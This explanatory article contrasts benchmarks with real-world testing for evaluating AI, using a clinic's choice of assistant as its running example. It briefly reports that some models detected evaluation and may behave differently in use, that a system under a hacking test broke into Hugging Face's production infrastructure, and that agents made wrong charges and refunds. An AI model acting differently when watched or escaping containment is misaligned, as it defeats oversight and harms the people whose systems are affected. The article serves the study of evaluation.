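# Benchmarks and real-world testing in the evaluation of AI systems: what each can show and how to combine them

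## Benchmarks, real-world tests and the questions each one answers

AI evaluation examines what a system can do, how often it fails, and how it affects the people who use it. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, buyers before paying for them, and governments when they worry about misuse. Most of this work takes one of two forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule, run on a system without its real users. Real-world testing puts people in front of the system or measures it once it is in service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, advises evaluators to use several kinds of test, not just benchmarks. Much of the argument over AI evaluation is about how far a good benchmark score is evidence that a system will work well in use.

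Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant to answer the questions that keep its phone lines busy, such as whether two medicines are safe together, what a blood result means, or whether a rash needs an appointment. Four vendors have each offered an assistant with a benchmark score, and the clinic's manager has to judge how useful the scores are.

### How a benchmark works

Building and running a benchmark takes four steps: choose the tasks, run the model, grade the outputs, and average the grades. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks these steps down further. A task can be closed-ended, where the model picks from set options, or open-ended, where it writes its own answer. "Which of these four drugs interacts with warfarin?" is closed-ended, and "explain this blood result to the patient" is open-ended. For closed-ended tasks, someone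 also has to write the correct answers in advance, and any mistake in them distorts the score.

Running the model involves many choices. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt, which may include worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The evaluator also fixes the version of the model, the tools it may use and the amount of text it may produce. Changing any of these can change the score, so a score describes a model in a particular set-up. This matters to the clinic because the vendor may have tested only the bare model, while the clinic will be buying a product with its own instructions and link to patient records.

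Questions with one right answer are easy to grade because a program can check the answers. Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model being tested, since models tend to favor their own output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes that test AI, says automatic grading lets evaluators collect many results and apply similar tests to different models.

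The last step is to average the results. If an assistant answers 352 of 400 questions correctly, it scores 88%. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's statistical work, points out that such a score can represent either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly these 400 questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions from which the 400 are a sample. The clinic is interested in generalized accuracy because its patients will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

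Generalized accuracy is also less certain. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the results is √(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.325. Dividing by √400 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 85% to 91%. A rival product that scored 86% could easily be as good. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

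An average score also hides how errors are distributed. NIST researchers found that a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of puzzles, one about reading small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table puzzles, the models answered fairly consistently when a question was repeated, and their errors were more concentrated in particular questions. On the logic puzzles, they were more likely to change their answer to the same question from one try to the next. A clinic buying a model would want to know which pattern to expect, because a patient who asks the same question twice might get two different answers.

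### What changes when people come in

When patients use the assistant, the questions are no longer fixed. One patient leaves out the medicine that matters, while another misspells it, asks about two things at once, gives up halfway and comes back the next day. Some type on a phone in a second language. The evaluator can no longer hold conditions constant, and mostly does not want to, because the clinic will face the same variety.

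What is measured also changes, from the output (the text the system produces) to the outcome (what happens to the person). *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the output as only the first step in a chain. It also matters whether anybody sees the output, how they understand it, whether they act on it, and what follows if they do. For example, a correct answer about a drug interaction doesn't help a patient who stops reading after the first line, and a wrong answer may do no harm if the patient calls the pharmacist anyway.

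Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, describe benchmark data as typically large-scale, static and retrospective, and as focused on the model in isolation. They consider benchmarks invaluable while a model is under development, but object that testing the model alone leaves out the setting in which most of the risks arise. Carro and colleagues explain that evaluators testing real-world impact treat the AI's help as an "intervention" and measure its effect, much as medical researchers would with a drug.

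### From the most controlled test to the most realistic

The kinds of test fall roughly on a line from most controlled to most realistic. Benchmarks are at the controlled end. Next comes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules. A red teamer might pose as a patient and try to get the system to reveal somebody else's test results. If 30 out of 100 attacks succeed, the clinic learns that the failure is possible and perhaps how to block it, but it can't conclude that 30% of its patients will run into it, because red teamers don't behave like ordinary patients.

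In a field test, as NIST uses the term, recruited people use a system in a realistic but arranged setting. The test can show what content people encounter, and NIST expects its own field tests to also show whom the interaction helps or harms. In a live trial, people use the system for their own work or needs, with real consequences.

Field tests differ greatly from live trials, though the two are easy to confuse. In the pilot of ARIA, NIST's program for testing AI applications with people, one set of instructions to field testers began "Suppose you want to plan a meal or recipe". The testers chatted with the application until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire that included an item on how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. NIST (2025) could therefore record an intention, but the task did not require anyone to buy the ingredients or eat the result.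 Similarly, a clinic that recruited volunteers to act out a symptom would learn a good deal about how people phrase questions and whether they follow the answers, but rather little about what a frightened parent does at night.

Post-deployment monitoring measures a system after it has gone into at least partial use, which puts it at the realistic end of the range of evaluations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why earlier tests cannot replace it. The same input can produce different outputs, real users interact with a system in far more ways than a test covers, and some models have detected that they were under evaluation, so they may behave differently in use. Monitoring in the paper's sense covers whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people fare with it, whether it is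 secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its large-scale effects.

Two further terms do not belong to any one point on the line. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. A randomized trial assigns people or tasks by chance to use AI or not, so that researchers can credit a difference in results to the AI. They can run one in an arranged setting or as a live trial. Official guidance on uplift is new: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency opened a first draft for comment on November 24, until February 22, 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the agency's term for AI.)

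### Three kinds of validity, and Goodhart's law

Any of these tests can mislead even when it is run carefully. Researchers classify the ways this happens as problems of validity, a term also used in psychology and the social sciences.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or property it is named after. A "medical advice" benchmark made up of licensing-exam questions may measure recall of textbook facts, which is only part of advising a patient.

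Internal validity is the degree to which the AI, rather than something else, caused a difference in results. If the patients who choose the assistant are younger and healthier than those who phone, they will make fewer repeat visits whether or not the assistant works. The standard remedy is random assignment, which makes the two groups alike on average before the test starts. The method has long been used outside AI. According to *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide from the poverty research center J-PAL, researchers affiliated with the center have run more than 1,100 such studies in more than 90 countries. The guide also discusses when the method is the wrong choice.

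External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks, places and times other than those tested. An assistant that served a city clinic well may do badly in a rural one where most patients are over seventy and the nearest hospital is an hour away. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, warns that systems that appear to work well in one evaluation may not do so in deployment, where people interact with them differently. It adds that results are specific to the time of testing, because the surroundings and some of the systems keep changing.

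Goodhart's law describes a different problem, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people who know about it change what they do. If the clinic pays its vendor according to the share of conversations that end without a call to staff, the vendor has a reason to build an assistant that is good at ending conversations. As the example suggests, the law applies to measures taken in real use as much as to benchmark scores.

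### What the clinic wants to know

The manager's questions do not all call for the same test.

| What the clinic wants to know | Test that could tell it | What the clinic or vendor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant get basic facts about medicines right? | Benchmark | Run several hundred questions with agreed answers |
| Which of the four products is most accurate? | Benchmark | Run the same questions on all four, under the same settings |
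| Can someone trick it into revealing another patient's records? | Red teaming | Pay skilled people to try |
| Do patients give it enough detail, and do they understand the replies? | Field test | Recruit volunteers and give them scenarios |
| Do nurses clear more messages, without more mistakes, when it drafts the replies? | Randomized live trial | Assign incoming messages by chance to be drafted with or without it |
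| Do patients reach the right care sooner? | Randomized live trial | Offer it to half the patients, chosen by chance, and follow both halves |
| Does it still work after the vendor updates the model? | Post-deployment monitoring | Check a sample of conversations every week |
| Does it cause rare but serious harm? | Red teaming, then monitoring | Search for the failure in advance, then log incidents |

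The last row shows why one good trial is not enough. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A trial with 500 conversations would have only about a 5% chance of including such a case, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the problem is absent. Red teamers might find the failure sooner, but they could not tell the clinic how common it is.

The clinic also has practical reasons to favor the tests at the top of the table. A benchmark can be finished in an afternoon and puts no patient at risk, while a trial of patients' health could take a year, by which time the vendor may be selling a different model. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, and adds that they cannot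 meet every objective. A small clinic is usually short of all three, so it will be tempted to use the benchmark in place of tests it doesn't have the means to run.

NIST uses the collective name TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for ways of checking AI systems. In its outline, evaluation is the general term, and testing is one strictly specified, repeatable method of evaluation. Verification checks a system against its specification, which the vendor can do alone. Validation checks that the system meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowledge of the clinic, including its patients, its staff and how it handles urgent messages at the weekend. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its product passed every test without having validated it for the clinic.

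### NIST and the three positions

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops methods of measurement and helps industry write standards. Its guidance on AI evaluation is voluntary, and Schwartz and colleagues state that its evaluation program does not define thresholds for passing or recommend one technique as the best for a purpose. Much of the recent guidance comes from a center within NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST dates the center's re-establishment as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

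People who accept the definitions above still disagree about which evidence should come first. Those who put benchmarks first want tests that anyone can repeat, that compare many systems on equal terms, and that don't require patients to take part.

Another approach puts real use first, because its supporters think the important facts about a system only appear once people are using it. Reva Schwartz, lead author of ARIA's design, expressed this idea at the program's launch in 2024. Schwartz wanted to look "beyond the model", as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*, and examine what happens when people use the technology in realistic settings.

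NIST's position is to use benchmarks and real-world tests together. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST gave weight to both generalizable and context-specific evaluations. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a method for combining tests to suit each organization's aims.

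## The case for relying on benchmarks

The first reason to rely on benchmarks is that they can provide evidence before there is any from real use. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone outside the company has used it, and a clinic has to choose among four assistants before it has installed any of them. If a model scores poorly, the developer can change it and run the same questions again.

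Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. Once the questions and answer key are written, another run takes little more than computing time. An outside team can check a score by running the same questions under the same settings, but it can't repeat a trial on last winter's patients. The clinic can give all four assistants identical questions, whereas four trials in four hospitals would mix up differences between the products with differences between the hospitals. And if an assistant recommends a fatal dose during a benchmark, a program marks the answer wrong and no patient is harmed.

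Government testing institutes make a version of this argument in *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, announced it in July as the network's first such document. The network wrote it for independent evaluators. It expects automated tests to be among the first that a new testing organization runs, and considers them particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool. This use is fairly modest but practical. The clinic could use a benchmark to rule out the two weakest assistants without relying on it to choose the best one.

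Comparing models on equal terms takes care. The network advises evaluators to always grade every model's answers by the same criteria. But an evaluator who wants to know the best each model can do may have to adapt the prompt to each one, because a model's results with an unsuitable prompt show little about what it could do with a better prompt.

The network also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate grading tend to drift toward testing things a machine can grade. A vendor might test dosages, because a program can check a number, and leave out whether an explanation would frighten the patient. The network advises evaluators to decide deliberately for each test whether to automate grading, and to compare the automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

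### Public tests and hidden questions

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants the government to build standard, public tests. Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and so has a commercial stake in the field. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that AI is gaining abilities much faster than people are gaining the means to check them. Mathematics is the exception. When an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the results included machine-checkable proofs that anyone could download and verify in minutes. The means of checking AI are much less developed in engineering, biotechnology and defense.

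Taylor proposes that NIST's AI center publish some of its evaluations of the most advanced models while keeping others classified, starting with biodefense, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic material to its origin. Engineers working alongside the models' developers would build the tests. Taylor compares this to chipmaking, where engineers measure a wafer at every step of production so that they can find which step went wrong in time to act. Federal agencies could create demand for the tests by requiring vendors to show which constraints they had checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. NIST's program for validating cryptographic modules, begun in 1995, created a market in this way.

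Taylor discusses a rival proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the AI companies that would test models they volunteer, up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. But Taylor's own plan also puts engineers inside those companies, and relies on published methods and reproducible results to keep them independent. If that is enough to keep embedded engineers honest, it might do the same for an industry-funded body, so publishing the tests seems to matter more than who employs the testers.

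One objection to public tests is that they show people what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this decades ago: the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust the standards because NIST developed them in the open. I think this analogy supports publishing test methods more than it supports publishing test questions.

A test question loses much of its value once it appears in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

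For this reason, NIST's newest testing program runs models on data that their developers never see. NIST (2026) launched the program, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Organizations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty, and eventually wants to have hundreds of tests.

The program opened with three tests, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size of each. A test on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, has 641 trials. One on human genome variants has 10,000. The third has 3,000 trials in which a model must recognize public safety events in images. NIST scores this test with a detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms. AITE is still mostly a design, since NIST launched it with results from only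 one model, listed as "Example Model 1". Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can decline to take part.

An evaluator can keep the questions private and still do most of what Taylor wants by publishing the method, the metric and the results. However, outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes.

Taylor's article also describes an exception to the claim that benchmarks put nobody at risk. In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole and got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A quiz about medicines could not lead to such a break-in, but when a benchmark gives a model tools and tasks to carry out, the test's safety depends on how well the evaluator has contained the model.

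### NIST's draft practices for benchmarks

A score is worth little if the evaluator ran the test carelessly, whether the questions are public or hidden. On January 30, 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and took comments until March 31. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, but also invited comments from people who read the results, such as procurement specialists. The draft has nine practices in three stages.

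Evaluators first define their objective and select benchmarks that fit it. They have to decide, among other things, whether they care about typical or extreme behavior. The clinic might want to know the system's average performance on questions about blood results and its worst-case performance on questions about overdoses.

The next stage is implementing and running the evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's design principles for this stage: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization, which means adjusting the set-up to bring out what a model can do. These principles can conflict. For example, asking every question ten times reduces uncertainty but multiplies the bill by ten. This stage also includes tracking results and finding bugs in the test itself.

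The final stage is analysis and reporting. NIST wants evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details of the evaluation and limit their claims to what the results support. It suggests they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

NIST's draft includes a table that, as Princeton University describes it, separates the aims that suit automated benchmarks from those that need other methods. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover red teaming, assessments that need specialist expertise, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of human uplift, so the clinic could not use it to find out whether its nurses work faster with the assistant. UK AISI reports that the network's members agree that evaluators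 should test complete AI systems and not only models, but have no settled practice for doing so.

Some of those who commented on the draft had experienced these limits. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups, draws on a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race when they recommend houses. When NFHA had people audit the raw data, they found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also noticed that the test breaks if a company withdraws the model that serves as the judge, which undermines repeatability, one of the reasons people value benchmarks.

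The groups concluded that tests in high-stakes fields should include human review, red teaming and field testing. But their complaint was partly that there are too few good benchmarks. They asked NIST to support new ones for housing, lending, employment and several other fields, because existing benchmarks were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that matter there.

The draft does not seem to have been finalized. The announcements from NIST's center included no final version in early December 2026, and the network's July guidance cites the initial public draft.

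### How precise a score can be

A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how to calculate the correct margin of error for benchmark accuracy (performance on these exact questions) and for generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). The two need different calculations.

Suppose a vendor asks its assistant 100 questions, five times each. The assistant gets 70 questions right every time, 20 right three times out of five, and 10 wrong every time. Its score is (70 × 1 + 20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0) / 100, or 82%.

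The benchmark's questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty in its accuracy score is whether the assistant would answer them differently in another round. The 80 questions with constant results add nothing to the estimated error. Each of the other 20 has an average of 0.6, and the variance of that average is 0.6 × 0.4 / (5 − 1), or 0.06. (Dividing by 4 instead of 5 corrects for the small number of tries.) These 20 variances add up to 1.2, and dividing by 100² gives the variance of the overall accuracy, 0.00012. Its square root is the standard error, about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 84%.

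Generalized accuracy treats the 100 questions themselves as a sample. Another 100 of the same kind might have included 15 that the assistant always gets wrong instead of 10, which could have lowered its score by five points. The calculation accounts for this variation by using the spread of the question averages. With 70 questions averaging 1, 20 averaging 0.6 and 10 averaging 0, the standard deviation is about 0.317. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the interval is 76% to 88%, nearly three times as wide.

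Asking the same questions more often does little to reduce the standard error. If the vendor had asked each question once and scored 82%, the standard error for generalized accuracy would have been about 3.8 points. Five tries per question bring it down to 3.2, and a thousand would bring it down only to about 3.0, because the 100 questions would be the same. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error.

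The margins also affect comparisons. Suppose a rival assistant scores 88%, with margins of the same size. Its lead on these exact questions is about four standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. On the wider population of questions, the lead is little more than one standard error, assuming the two results are independent. Comparing the assistants question by question would make the estimate of the lead somewhat more precise, because they often find the same questions hard.

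Good practice can also use up questions quickly. The network advises evaluators never to adjust their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, and calls failing to keep the two sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning. Out of 100 questions, that might leave 25 for the final score, with a standard error of about 6.3 points and an interval of roughly 12 points either way. A vendor with a small benchmark would probably want to use a different split or write more questions.

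#### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Instead of only averaging the answers, it estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. An assistant with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. The word "mixed" refers to the fact that the method treats ability as a fixed quantity and the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers. The evaluator can then estimate generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole population of difficulties, including ones that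 no question in the benchmark happens to have.

The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, for example that the difficulties follow a bell curve. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the narrow interval will mislead. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check the assumptions, and that these checks can expose problems in the benchmark's design.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach by comparing statistical methods on 22 models and the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model had the narrowest intervals, and the simple average of one answer per question had the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much too wide, so an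 evaluator using it could miss a real difference between two models.

The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged their own questions. If the first explanation is right, a pharmacist who looks through a benchmark for the clinic shouldn't assume that the assistant will be safe on the questions that look easy.

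"Generalized" has a narrow meaning here. If pharmacists wrote the vendor's 100 questions, generalized accuracy means accuracy on other questions that such pharmacists might write. It does not cover the messages patients send, and repetition or modeling will not extend it to them. NIST acknowledges the wider problem in a list of open research questions, where it describes some evaluation results as "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

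### Whether benchmarks can measure reliability

Even a precise accuracy figure may not show how dependable a system is. A second assistant that gets 10 of the vendor's questions right every time and the other 90 right on four tries out of five would also score 82% on average. The clinic could find the topics the original assistant always gets wrong and send those to a nurse. That would not work with the second assistant, which might get almost anything wrong on a given day.

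The Princeton researchers think this fault lies in how people use benchmarks, and that better benchmarks can correct it. They told NIST that reliability testing "fits naturally within the automated benchmark paradigm", citing their study of 14 models, which used over 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. The published version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

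They tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. That team could find the errors because the tasks were open to inspection, which they would not be in a hidden test.

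Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had a language model reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They asked the agents how confident they were in their work and used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

The twelve measures fall under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of tries that succeed, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the clinic's example, the original assistant scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.42, although their accuracy is identical. An assistant that failed every time would score 1, so the score means little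 unless accuracy is reported with it.

Most robustness scores are ratios. If rewording the questions cut an assistant's accuracy from 82% to 74%, its score on that measure would be 74/82, or 0.90. Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

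Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models' confidence matched their results more closely. The newest models were also safer, breaking fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

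How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The clinic could let such a system draft replies for a nurse to check, but should be much more reluctant to let it write to patients directly.

The study gives good evidence that a benchmark can detect unreliability, since running ordinary benchmark tasks repeatedly and with variations revealed differences that a single accuracy score misses. Its findings about the models are less certain because they rest on two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and on a language model's judgment of what counts as a violation. The conditions were also artificial, because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and the customers in τ-bench were simulated. Rabanser and colleagues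 recommend using their measures alongside human oversight and monitoring.

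## The case for testing AI in real use

Supporters of real-world testing argue that the value and dangers of an AI system depend on what people do with it, and that no fixed set of tasks includes those people, their workplaces or their habits. Adding questions to a benchmark wouldn't fix this, because someone has to choose them in advance, when nobody knows how a clinic's patients will describe a rash or what its nurses will stop checking once they have an AI assistant. People also change their behavior in response to a system, so some of what an evaluator needs to see doesn't exist until the system is in use.

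### First- and second-order effects

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI by their distance from the output. First-order effects concern the immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate or contains a stereotype. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system, such as changes in how people behave or work. If the clinic's assistant correctly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, that is a first-order success. Second-order effects would include the patient no longer asking the pharmacist about anything, or the nurses getting out of practice at spotting dangerous combinations. These could happen even if every answer was correct.

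Most benchmarks for systems that generate text are single-turn: each question and answer stands alone, with no user and no earlier conversation. People come to rely too much on a chatbot over many conversations, and Schwartz and colleagues say it is hard to write benchmark tasks that naturally bring this out. They accept that multi-turn benchmarks are more realistic, but think even the best collections of benchmarks give only a partial view of what happens in use.

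They want evaluators to first ask the people affected what matters in their setting, and to define those concerns precisely enough to measure. Evaluators would then collect data through red teaming and field tests. A field test should run over several sessions, days or weeks apart, so evaluators can see how people adapt. It should use random assignment and record what people do as well as what the system produces. Hundreds or thousands of participants would describe what happened to them instead of grading answers as right or wrong. Contamination also becomes less likely, because it is hard to anticipate what thousands of people will type.

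*Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its claim that a single-turn test can't show the effects of repeated use is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether field tests can show them. A test lasting a few weeks might show nurses checking fewer of the AI's answers, but probably not losing a skill. *Reality Check* also warns that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically produce knowledge about the workforce or society.

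### Failures the clinic would find only in use

Patients leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to people in the UK and had them ask a chatbot for help deciding what to do. In a sample of 30 conversations, the researchers found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The participants worked from a prepared description of the case, whereas a real patient would first have to notice the symptoms and realize that they mattered. The chatbots were old models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but a benchmark question that already lists every symptom can't show whether they are.

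Staff may also come to trust the assistant too much. Suppose 5% of the replies it drafts contain a mistake, and nurses at first catch 80% of the mistakes. Then 1% of patients receive a wrong reply. After six months of mostly good drafts, the nurses are skimming and catch only 40%, so 3% of patients receive a wrong reply, although the assistant is as accurate as before. If the vendor then improved the assistant so that only 4% of drafts had mistakes, its benchmark score would rise, but 2.4% of patients would still receive a wrong reply, more than at the start.

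The questions patients ask change with the season. Suppose the assistant is right about hay fever 95% of the time and about coughs and fevers 80% of the time. In June, when 70% of these questions are about hay fever, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80, or 90.5%. In January, when only 20% are about hay fever, its accuracy is 83%. The share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 9.5% to 17%, even though the product hasn't changed. The clinic could have predicted this from a benchmark with separate scores for each topic, but only if it knew what its patients ask about each month, which it would learn by monitoring.

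### Plans for measuring use at scale

Schwartz has since worked with others to turn the argument into methods. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans large, sponsor-funded trials of commercial AI systems. The paper uses Waters's term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their needs. FRAME aims to measure this variety, which benchmarks treat as noise to remove.

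FRAME's design runs the same scenarios in two ways. Panels of remote participants work through them however they like, and scripted chatbot sessions test the system under ideal conditions. Because both use the same scoring rules, the difference in scores should show how users affect the results. If the clinic's assistant gave the right advice in 90% of scripted sessions but only 60% of panelists ended up with the right plan, the clinic would know that much of the problem lay in how people and the assistant interacted. It might then learn from the logs whether people had left out symptoms or ignored the advice.

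Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence: what a model can do in principle, what happened in a particular setting, and what happens across many settings over time. They illustrate this with a field study of a workplace that had adopted generative AI. An organization that had seen only benchmark results might have expected the tools to save time. Observers instead found employees handling several AI tasks at once, taking on a wider range of work and having more fragmented days. A benchmark would miss these effects, but a study of one workplace belongs to the second layer and doesn't show how common they are.

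*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage process that runs from asking stakeholders about their concerns to monitoring the system in use. In its example, a school worries about over-reliance on a chatbot, and evaluators turn this concern into something they can count, such as how often teachers review AI-generated quizzes before using them. The clinic could also log how often nurses edit a draft before sending it. Evaluators also recruit people who don't use AI, since a system can affect them too. For instance, if the clinic moves staff from the phones to the chat service, patients who can only phone may wait longer.

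The CIRCLE paper acknowledges that this is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and that many organizations couldn't do it alone. Both papers propose evaluation designs and illustrate them with examples, but neither yet shows that the methods lead to better decisions. FRAME's panels are field tests rather than live trials, and they sometimes substitute a safer task for a dangerous one.

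### Monitoring after release

NIST's report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, gives three reasons to keep measuring a system once people depend on it. Monitoring can confirm that the system works reliably under real conditions. It can detect unforeseen outputs and drift, a gradual change in the system's performance or in the data it receives. And it can reveal unexpected consequences when the system enters a new or changing setting.

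The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal experts, another had 26 experts from outside government, and the largest had 157 people from companies, universities and other organizations. The researchers sorted passages from the papers and comments from the workshops into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it checks | What the clinic might do |
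|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Have a nurse grade 50 answers a week and watch for a decline |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and responds quickly | Log outages and delays, especially on Monday mornings |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Track how many of the assistant's mistakes nurses correct |
| Security | Whether people can attack or misuse the system | Look for attempts to obtain other patients' records |
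| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, rules and policies | Check how long the vendor keeps conversations |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects are good for people | Compare notes with other clinics on whether patients now seek care later |

The first row would be harder for the clinic than it looks, because a patient's question, unlike a benchmark question, doesn't come with an answer key. Rao and colleagues found that correct answers for checking a deployed system are often late, costly or unavailable. Asking users is not a good substitute. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

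Other barriers affect every category. There are no trusted standards for what to monitor or how. The vendor knows when it changed the model and the clinic knows what happened to the patient, but trade secrets and privacy rules can stop them from combining this information. More detailed logs make failures easier to find but also expose more about patients. Monitoring costs money and needs trained staff, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Studying the problem can also be slow. One participant described waiting months for an organization to approve field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

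Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, and the researchers found more gaps in that category than in any other. They suggest that the subject may be underexplored, which supports the case for real-world testing. But the report mostly collects the views of people who already work on monitoring. It is good evidence of what they find difficult, but it contains little about how much harm monitoring prevents.

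### Who the system fails

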